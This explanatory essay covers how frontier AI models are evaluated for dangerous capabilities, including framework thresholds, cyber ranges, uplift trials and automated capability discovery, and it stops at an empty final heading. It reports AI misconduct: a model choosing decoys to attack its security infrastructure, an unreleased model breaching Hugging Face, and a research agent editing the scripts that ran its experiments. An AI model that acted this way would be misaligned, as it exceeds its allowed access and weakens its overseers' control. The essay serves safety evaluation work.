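# Searching for dangerous capabilities in language models and new risks in video generation models

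## What evaluators look for and why they want to find it early

Dangerous capability evaluations test AI models for abilities that could enable severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or guiding someone through the production of a biological weapon. AI companies do most of this testing on their own models, usually before release, and government institutes and independent organisations do some. The results inform decisions about how tightly to guard a model, who gets access to it and, occasionally, whether to keep building it.

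Evaluators face three questions. How can they detect a dangerous ability before someone does damage with it? What new risks do video generators add, given that their clips often include sound and that tests built for text miss some of what can go wrong in them? And how can evaluators test for the abilities of systems that do not exist yet?

### How a model comes by its abilities

A large language model is a program that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to produce text one small piece at a time. In training, the model predicts the next piece of an enormous quantity of text, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next ones. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on scored tasks, where the software strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Abilities such as translating French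 or spotting a bug in a program appear because they help with prediction or with the score, without anyone writing rules for them, and developers learn about them by testing the model.

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) warned that a developer could produce a model skilled in deception, cyber offence or weapons design without trying to. Twenty-one researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes wrote the paper.

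An agent is a model that a developer has connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can act. It runs in a loop. The model proposes a step, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes another. An agent with the right tools can attack a computer, while a chatbot can at worst explain how to do it.

Most testing focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Shevlane and colleagues noted that causing harm on a large scale is difficult and that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail at it. The models that matter most are therefore the ones that do well across many kinds of task. Frontier models are also the newest, so researchers have had the least time to understand them.

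### Capability, propensity and risk

A capability is something a model can do, while a propensity is something it tends to do in practice. Risk is the likelihood and size of actual harm. It depends on both capability and propensity, and on many factors outside the model, including who can use it, what safeguards surround it, and what an attacker could do without it.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, shows how widely a model's capability and propensity can differ. Astra is very good at writing exploits, which are pieces of code that use a software flaw to gain unauthorised control of a machine. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and chained them together, so that opening a single file in the browser ran Astra's commands on the computer itself. In a hardened operating system, it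 combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to full control. It also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model builds exploits from publicly known flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had leaked into the training data, so it assembled 20 more recent flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol, on these too, and it also discovered and used two unreported flaws.

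Yet Astra was less likely than Sol to misuse the skill. OpenAI tested both models with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, to seek forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol 59%. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard or impossible exploit tasks and planted decoys that let them try to break into the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing the task. Sol went for the decoys in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

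Those refusal rates are good, but refusing doesn't remove the capability. Astra failed to refuse roughly one request in twelve, and an attacker can ask again. Someone who steals a model's weights may be able to remove its refusals altogether, which is one reason Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives for protecting the weights. Shevlane and colleagues therefore proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developers' intentions.

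The rule works better for misuse than for loss of control. In misuse, a human supplies the bad intent, so the model's own tendencies matter mainly as an obstacle to get past. But if the model itself might sabotage its developers, its tendencies matter as much as its capabilities, and a developer who ignored them would overstate the danger. Google therefore considers evidence about propensity in its decisions about misalignment, where a model pursues something its developers did not intend. Google also distinguishes inherent risk, assessed before any safeguards, from the residual risk that remains after them. Astra's inherent risk was high. OpenAI tried to lower the residual risk with monitoring and by initially limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

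### The domains that developers test

Developers limit this kind of testing to harm on a very large scale. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts the bar at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Five domains come up again and again:

- Biological and chemical weapons: can the model help people with basic training make a known agent, or help experts devise a new one?
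- Cyberattack: can it find and exploit flaws in well-protected systems, alone or for someone else?
- AI research and development: can it speed up or take over the work of building better AI, and so bring every other danger closer?
- Loss of control: can it evade oversight, sabotage the work it does for people, or resist shutdown?
- Harmful manipulation: can it systematically change what people believe and do when the stakes are high?

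The list depends partly on what companies think they can test. OpenAI applies five criteria before it tracks a domain closely. There must be a plausible causal path to severe harm, a test must be able to measure the ability, and the harm must be severe, new (nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Manipulation does not meet OpenAI's criteria. The first version of its framework had a persuasion category, but the company removed it in April 2025, arguing that persuasion did not fit. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive" and pointed out that the old top threshold had described content able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief.

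Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made the opposite decision a few months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new threshold for manipulation, though Google still labels it exploratory and describes the research behind it as nascent. The two companies seem to agree that the measurement is immature, but disagree about whether that is a reason to leave the domain out.

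The lists have also become coarser since 2023. Shevlane and colleagues named nine dangerous capabilities, and several, such as long-horizon planning and situational awareness, contribute to harm more than they are harms themselves. Situational awareness includes a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested. They expected the worst scenarios to combine several abilities, and noted that a user, a hired worker or another AI system can supply one the model lacks. A model can therefore contribute to a catastrophe without having every skill required.

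### Early warning

Shevlane and colleagues argued that developers should start testing long before a model's release. Before a large training run, developers would test weaker models, both earlier ones and small experimental ones, and try to forecast how the planned model would score. During the run, they would repeat the tests at regular intervals. A worrying result could justify delaying or pausing the run, changing the data or the method, or settling for a smaller model. Shevlane and colleagues also warned about fixes that improve the test score without solving the underlying problem. Testing would continue after release because users find applications that nobody foresaw.

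One reason to start early is that a model can do harm before its release. In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, the model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring that model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A better estimate would have been useful before the test began.

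The other reason to look early is that safeguards take time to build. Thresholds help with this, and version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April 17, 2026, has the most explicit system of them. Google first traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm. It then identifies the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm, and calls this a critical capability level. For cyberattack, for example, a model reaches the critical level if it can help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

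Google assesses its models at intervals, so a model could cross a critical level between two assessments. The company therefore sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, though deciding how far below is hard. An alert is meant to go off when a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google's staff then work out how close the model really is, with outside experts where needed, and draw up a response plan. If they judge that the model is still far from the critical level, they may move the alert threshold. That is sensible when a test turns out to have been too easy, but it leaves the company judging its own models, and Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

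Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which cover capabilities that could cause significant but less than severe harm. They differ from alert thresholds, which signal that severe harm may soon be possible. Flynn and colleagues say the purpose of tracked levels is to spot less extreme risks sooner. Google has defined two so far. One covers help with smaller-scale chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, and a model reaches it when Google can no longer rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. Google sets alert thresholds only for critical levels, but it also tests how close a model is to the tracked levels.

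Evaluations gave little warning in Astra's case. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest cyber threshold in its framework. It confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached it, and released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). In the four weeks before release, the company tightened security, strengthened its safeguards, and paused the Astra work that did not yet meet the new requirements. Shevlane and colleagues had hoped that tests on weaker models would forecast dangerous capabilities, but this warning came from tests on a model that already had the capability or very nearly had it.

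### How the developers' frameworks differ

OpenAI's framework, whose current version dates from April 2025, uses two thresholds in each domain it tracks. A "High" capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys the model. A "Critical" capability opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, has four thresholds, none of them specifically about cyberattacks.

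| Domain | Google, version 3.1 | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | One critical and one tracked level, also covering radiological and nuclear weapons | High and Critical | Two thresholds, for known and for novel weapons |
| Cyberattack | One critical level | High and Critical | No separate threshold |
| AI research and development | Two critical levels, for acceleration and for automation | High and Critical | One threshold |
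| Loss of control | One tracked level | Under research, no threshold | One threshold, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings |
| Harmful manipulation | One critical level, exploratory | Not tracked | No separate threshold |

Even where all three companies watch the same domain, they set different thresholds, so a model could easily cross one company's threshold but not another's. For AI research, OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic looks for a doubling of the overall rate of AI progress that it can plausibly attribute to automation, or for models that could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. Google's automation level is reached when AI can do all the work of any one of its teams that improve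 AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

The larger disagreement is about what a company should do once a model crosses a threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That may well be right. Under the new policy, crossing a threshold no longer obliges Anthropic to stop, although the company says it can still pause whenever it sees fit and has made some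 commitments that depend on what competitors do.

As written, OpenAI's framework is stricter. It calls for halting further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. With Astra, however, OpenAI paused some of the work and continued the rest under tighter controls. It has since announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it will revise the framework. These documents began as voluntary promises, but the law is starting to impose requirements too. A companion document (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how OpenAI's practices meet new requirements in California and the European Union.

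None of the three frameworks specifies exactly which test result would put a model over a threshold. Anthropic states that it cannot yet give highly specific detail about which evaluations will decide this. It had already faced this difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6. In a note of February 10, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model did not cross the AI research threshold then in force, but added that confidently ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

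## Turning a feared harm into a scored test

The companies' thresholds describe harm in words, so evaluators have to turn them into tests that produce a number. They first write a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a particular attacker could use an AI model to cause a particular harm. They then pick out the steps where the model could make the difference, build tasks that stand in for those steps, and decide how to score the tasks and what score should count as a warning. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) goes through the whole process for cyberattacks.

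### From threat model to warning score

Google first studied at least ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, state espionage and worms. It divided each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. For each attack, one or two experts estimated what every phase had cost the attacker and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. This narrowed a general worry about AI and hacking to the question of which parts of an attack AI would make cheaper.

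Google then identified four skills that such attacks require: gathering information about a target, writing attack software, using existing tools, and staying hidden. With an outside company, it built 50 capture-the-flag challenges to test these skills and rated 12 of them as hard. In each challenge, the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, which software can check automatically.

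A model's score depends partly on how many attempts it gets. Google gave its models between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted a challenge as solved if a single attempt succeeded. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 10% chance of solving the challenge in ten attempts and an 87% chance in 200. The right number of attempts depends on how much time and money the imagined attacker has, which developers rarely specify. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, compared how 12 companies describe attackers in their safety frameworks. The startup Magic imagined a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others wrote "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining either term, and Cohere,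 Naver and Nvidia described no attacker at all.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models. On two of the 11 it found an unintended shortcut, but Google's experts counted them because they thought it could probably have solved them properly. The result put the model over Google's alert threshold. Google had expected these challenges to become too easy for its models and had already commissioned 13 harder ones, each simulating a complete attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and the experts concluded that it had not reached the critical level.

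That zero is good evidence that the model could not carry out such attacks alone. It is weaker evidence about the critical level, which depends on how much the model helps an attacker, because a human could take over where the model gets stuck. Like other companies, Google left its experts to judge whether the model had reached that level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against standards adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

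Some harms have no past cases to study. Google does not try to calculate the harm that automated AI research might cause, but tests models on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that each take a person several hours. These cover only a small part of what AI researchers do, so Google treats a low score as a sign that the model is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. A high score would be harder to interpret. Multiple-choice questions about biology have the same weakness, because the knowledge they test is necessary for an attack but not sufficient.

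### Automated tests, expert red-teaming and uplift trials

Question sets and capture-the-flag challenges are automated tests. They take work to build, but evaluators can then easily run them on every new version of a model and compare the results. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions, written by virologists, about problems that come up in the laboratory. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of expert virologists on such questions in their own specialties. The research nonprofit METR (2026) points out that it remained unclear whether a novice could use the model's knowledge to do laboratory work otherwise beyond them.

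Automated tests can also miss what happens between tasks. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risks, uses complete attack scenarios in its *CyScenarioBench* because models often perform individual tasks well but fail to sequence them or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the operational risk. The failures it describes seem to show that these tests overestimate it, since a model that cannot connect the steps is less dangerous than you would expect from its scores on each one.

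In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. For biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google's experts wrote detailed scenarios, divided them into stages and summarised what an attacker could learn about each stage from the internet alone. They then tried to get something more useful out of Gemini 3 Pro, but using it mostly just saved them time. In the nuclear scenarios, its answers were generally accurate and actionable but contained little that was not already on the web.

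Red-teamers can follow up a promising answer, which a fixed question set doesn't allow. But red-teaming takes a lot of specialists' time, and the result depends on which specialists take part. Specialists also know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so their tests may overstate what a novice would gain. Google's outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for technically trained users in biology and chemistry, but was of minimal and sometimes negative use to people with less training.

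Human uplift trials measure that gain directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, then compare how well they do. These trials come closest to answering the question in the threat model, but they are slow and expensive. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such evaluations, lists some of the difficulties. Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they have to guess which characteristics matter and find volunteers who share them. Company employees are convenient to recruit but may be more technically skilled than many of the people the company is worried about. Detecting a modest effect also requires many participants, often for weeks.

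One example is the largest public trial of hands-on biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, the use of a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use frontier models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, which normally screen for dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received no protocols and had to work out which materials to ask for.

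The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks (growing cells, cloning DNA and producing a virus). Four people with access to models did so (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). With so few finishers, the trial could have missed a substantial effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This makes a very large effect unlikely, but the true effect could be anything from a slight drop in the success rate to a doubling.

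Participants with models tended to get further before failing, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. But in the cloning task, the models frequently produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Models seem to help far more with tasks done on a screen than they did in the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and completed coding tasks. One cohort had ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, and the other had 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience. According to Zhang, participants with models were about four times as accurate as those with internet search. The difference from the laboratory trial is probably partly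 because laboratory work requires hands-on skill. Participants in a written test can also just submit the model's answer.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift trials should describe how AI changes the way people work rather than aim for statistical significance, because nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from them. The record of where participants got stuck is more informative than the count of nine successes among 153 people. But companies use such trials when they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and for that they need some estimate of the size of the effect. Google considered preliminary results from the laboratory trial when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, although the participants had used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

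A cyber trial went out of date even faster. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues ran it for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026, and reported the results in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026). They gave 157 people three chains of hacking challenges and let half of them use AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among more technical participants, but the effects were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Half of those with AI access were also slowed by refusals.

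The trial appeared in May 2026. In June, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in April. Given simple prompts that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The trial had measured how much a chatbot helps a person who does the hacking, but a person using the agent hardly needed to do any hacking.

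### A simulated attack on a corporate network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built a more demanding automated test called The Last Ones. It is a cyber range, a simulated network of computers with deliberate weaknesses. To take over the whole network, an agent must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it could break in from outside. AISI counts how many steps the agent completes as well as how often it finishes, so evaluators can see models improving before any of them reaches the end.

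Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to reach it. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026 and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results for this checkpoint and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

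| Model version | Completed The Last Ones | Completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | None |

Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, involves an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. The newer version finished the range. Both versions had the same name, and anyone who relied on the first version's result would have underestimated the newer one. AISI expects that a larger computing budget would raise scores further.

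The ranges are easier to attack than many real networks because they have no active defenders, little of the software that companies use to detect intruders, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. An agent that succeeds in three attempts out of ten has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, but a real defender might notice the first failure and shut the agent out. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

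### The dispute over Firefox

Missing defences were also central to a dispute about Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 72% of the time, compared with about 1% for Opus 4.6. Critics objected that the model had not attacked Firefox as people use it. The test environment imitated version 147 of the browser but lacked some of its critical defences. Nearly all the full successes also depended on the same two flaws, which developers have since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%.

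The critics are right that 72% is not the chance of Mythos Preview breaking into somebody's browser. The figure is more useful as a measure of how much the model had improved on Opus 4.6, because an easy environment alone does not explain why it succeeded so much more often. A wider set of tests can help settle whether the improvement was real.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found a large improvement in building exploits, above the earlier trend. One of the biggest jumps was on ExploitBench, which leaves standard defences switched on, so tests that turn them off can't explain the whole improvement. However, ExploitBench gives a model full marks for running its own code inside the browser's sandbox, which limits what a web page can do to the rest of the computer. The model doesn't have to escape the sandbox, as an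 attacker would to take control of the whole machine.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited software tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

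Later models have weakened the objection about defences but not removed it. GPT-6 Astra broke out of a hardened browser in OpenAI's tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones, so how dangerous it appears still depends on which targets the testers choose.

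### Tests that models outgrow

A test can also become saturated, meaning that models score near the maximum and the test no longer separates a strong model from a much stronger one. This now happens quickly. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. AISI estimates that each of its six longest tasks outside the ranges would take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed a limit on computing.

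Public benchmarks have fared no better. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that evaluations "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". She also cites David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, who said his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025 his team considered those benchmarks useless.

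Replacement tests do not last long either. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro failed the harder scenarios, which came from Irregular's CyScenarioBench. By June 2026, according to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed 29% of its runs on that benchmark, and Mythos 5, its successor, completed 37%. That same month, Epoch AI listed ExploitBench among the new tests on which models could still score higher. In September, Astra got a perfect score on it, possibly helped by leaked answers.

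A benchmark can saturate well below 100% if some of its tasks are impossible. ExploitGym, another new benchmark, tests whether models can take control of software using 898 real flaws, but its creators estimate that only 60–70% of the flaws allow this. A model that scores 60% may therefore have almost nothing left to solve, though a reader unaware of the impossible tasks would think it had much room to improve.

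When a test saturates, evaluators can miss a large difference between models. Several early comparisons made GPT-5.5 look about as capable as Mythos Preview, partly because both scored near the top of the scale and partly because some testers had used the weaker, earlier version of Mythos Preview. Similarly, a nearly perfect score can trigger a developer's alert threshold, but developers cannot tell from that score how far past the threshold the model is.

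AISI is building new ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Sperisen and colleagues also think cyber tests now need live defenders, but they warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build. The results would also depend on the defenders' skill, so evaluators would have to keep the defence the same for every model to compare how well the models attack.

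## Looking for abilities that nobody listed in advance

Capture-the-flag challenges and virology questions test for harms that somebody has already imagined. A model could do badly on all of them and still have a dangerous ability that no threat model covers. To find such abilities, evaluators try to predict them, let experts probe a model freely, have one model invent tasks for another, and study what happens when people use a model.

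### Foresight

In *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) described how Google DeepMind looked for new risks while developing its early Gemini models. They argued that foresight works best in mixed teams, which need to understand both what is technically new about a system and how people and institutions will use it. The company's researchers assessed the likely impact of models still in development, mapped the risks of generative models in general, and traced existing harms to their causes. A panel of senior experts reviewed the work and could ask for more. Its reviews of early models that handled both images and text showed that existing bias tests did not cover the new combinations of input and output, so researchers developed new tests.

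That case involved a familiar harm in a new setting. Predicting a new ability is harder. In July 2023, Google DeepMind and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a roundtable on where AI was heading. CSET's summary lists five ways developers were extending their systems: handling several media, using tools, reasoning and planning more deeply, remembering more, and interacting with other AI systems. All five are now common in frontier models.

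The summary also lists abilities to test for, including cyberattack, manipulation and autonomous replication, in which a model acquires resources and copies itself. The participants had identified interaction between AI systems as one of the five trends, but the list includes no ability that only a group of systems would have. CSET warned that evaluations could at best give an early indication of some risks.

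### Open-ended expert probing

In open-ended red-teaming, testers explore a model without a set scenario or a fixed list of harms and pursue whatever looks odd. Google DeepMind's testers, for example, changed their approach during a conversation depending on how Gemini replied, and found unusual cases in which it behaved unsafely. METR's template for developers' safety frameworks, based partly on the European Union's Code of Practice for AI, also includes open-ended testing to find such cases.

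Testers who are free to look anywhere still tend to look in the same places. *STAR* (2024), which proposes more structured red-teaming, notes that testers gravitate towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, especially if they are rewarded for finding harms that are easy to identify. They also draw on their own experience, so a team of people with similar backgrounds will miss similar problems. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports on a public red-teaming exercise that tried to correct for this. It cites criticism that in-house teams know too much about the system they are testing, rely on the developer's categories of harm, and are not diverse enough.

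Public exercises probably help most with everyday harms, where users know things that developers don't. They are less likely to reveal that a model can help design a nerve agent, because few members of the public would recognise a good answer.

A red team's findings also depend on its instructions, the number of rounds it gets and the tools the model can use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore cautions that failing to find a risk does not necessarily mean the risk is low, particularly if the red team had little time or access.

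### Models that invent tasks for other models

Automated search can try far more tasks than a human team. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, used one model, the "scientist", to explore the abilities of another, the "subject". The two can be copies of the same model. Their algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. The scientist reads a sample of tasks from an archive, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating "Hello, world!"
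2. It proposes a new family of tasks and writes a short program containing two examples, the instructions and a scoring rule. If a task has a single correct answer, the program checks for it. Otherwise, GPT-4o judges the response.
3. The subject tries the tasks, and the scientist uses the results to correct mistakes and adjust the difficulty, over up to five rounds.
4. Software finds the five most similar tasks in the archive, and GPT-4o decides whether the new family is "interestingly new". If it isn't, the scientist discards it.
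5. The subject makes five attempts at whatever survives, and a success rate of 60% counts as a success. The result goes into the archive as an ability or a failure.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks and cost about $450. Lu and colleagues sorted the tasks into 25 groups, including legal interpretation, recipes, poetry and debugging. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues, a variant the researchers could not find online. But when asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, it answered 10 instead of 12.

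Lu and colleagues then had people recruited online check the results. The raters considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on GPT-4o's answers mostly matched those of the automated judge, with an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1. F1 combines the share of the judge's reported successes that are real with the share of real successes that the judge identifies. The judge was slightly too generous, and agreement fell on the tasks that people rated very difficult. As tasks got harder, GPT-4o's success rate fell sharply according to the raters but barely changed according to the judge. The judge therefore seems to be least reliable on hard tasks, where an unexpected ability would matter most.

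One of the successes the paper highlights looks doubtful. GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from three views. The front view has a square with four-unit sides under a triangle three units high, for a total height of seven units if read literally, but the side view gives a total height of five. GPT-4o called the object a square pyramid, although the side view includes a rectangle below the triangle. The scientist had apparently written an inconsistent puzzle, and neither the judge nor the researchers caught it.

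The search also produced far more results than anyone could usefully read. Lu and colleagues asked online participants which tasks were surprising, but the participants flagged about 37% of the tasks. GPT-4o's predictions of what people would find surprising did not match the researchers' views either, so the researchers picked the examples by hand.

The experiment has further limits as a search for dangerous abilities. None of the 25 groups concerns a dangerous ability, and the tasks were single text exchanges, so the search could not have found anything that requires an agent with tools. The 60% rule is also wrong for this purpose. A single success was enough in Google's hacking challenges, but this algorithm would count an ability as a failure if it rarely works.

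Later systems have developed the idea in different directions. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) has a model divide a field into separate abilities and write tasks for each, then chooses the most informative abilities to test. In mathematics, this produced 78 abilities and more than 8,500 tasks. The method covers a field more evenly, but someone still has to choose the field. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* describes a 2026 system that evolves tasks and models together, making new models by merging old ones. It is designed to create models with new skills, so it could produce abilities that evaluators would then have to look for.

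Automated search is good at trying things that a person wouldn't. The search in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) tried short strings of characters from mixed scripts, with no clear request. Models often wrote that the text was unreadable and that they should ask for clarification, but then kept writing, sometimes until they hit the length limit. Models have had less success designing useful tests of serious abilities. METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

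### Learning from use and incidents

Developers discover some abilities only when a system is doing real work. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects developers' accounts of behaviour they had not anticipated. One concerns The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI and two universities built to do machine learning research on its own. It edited the scripts that ran its experiments, some of which had been hitting a time limit. OpenAI learned what its unreleased model could do through the Hugging Face breach, which was much more damaging.

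Weidinger and colleagues treated incidents as a check on predictions, because incidents show which predicted harms occur and which harms nobody predicted. Developers can also learn from ordinary use. Based on earlier releases, Google DeepMind expected people to ask Gemini about medicine, employment and current affairs, so it paid particular attention to the model's answers on those subjects. The company also launched products in stages, starting with trusted testers, and updated its test prompts to cover newly discovered weaknesses. Evaluators can add an ability found this way to their list and check every later model for it.

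However, an incident may do harm before anyone learns from it. Weidinger and colleagues connect this with the Collingridge dilemma, in which people understand a technology's effects best once it is widely used, when it is much harder to change.

Companies also have reasons not to disclose incidents. CSET's roundtable report suggested limiting the liability of companies that disclose problems responsibly. According to CSET, the EU's AI Act now requires developers of the most advanced models to track and report serious incidents. But companies can report only the misuse they notice, and competent attackers try to hide it.

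Even when the evidence exists, it may be hard to find in millions of lines of agent records. *Hodoscope* (2026) presents a tool that ranks agents' actions so that a reviewer sees unusual ones early, without anyone having to define misbehaviour first. On three sets of test records, a reviewer using the tool would reach the first known case of misbehaviour after reading 4 to 49 times less text than one who read actions at random.

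Developers could instead ask an AI judge to read everything and report whatever looks wrong, but the judge may miss problems it hasn't been told to look for. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) planted ten kinds of hidden manipulation in models' answers and asked AI judges to find them. The judges did best when looking for one named kind, worse with definitions of all ten, and worst with no definitions. Even with all ten definitions, OpenAI's o3 missed a third of the cases and GPT-5.4 missed nearly a fifth.

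### Estimating what remains undiscovered

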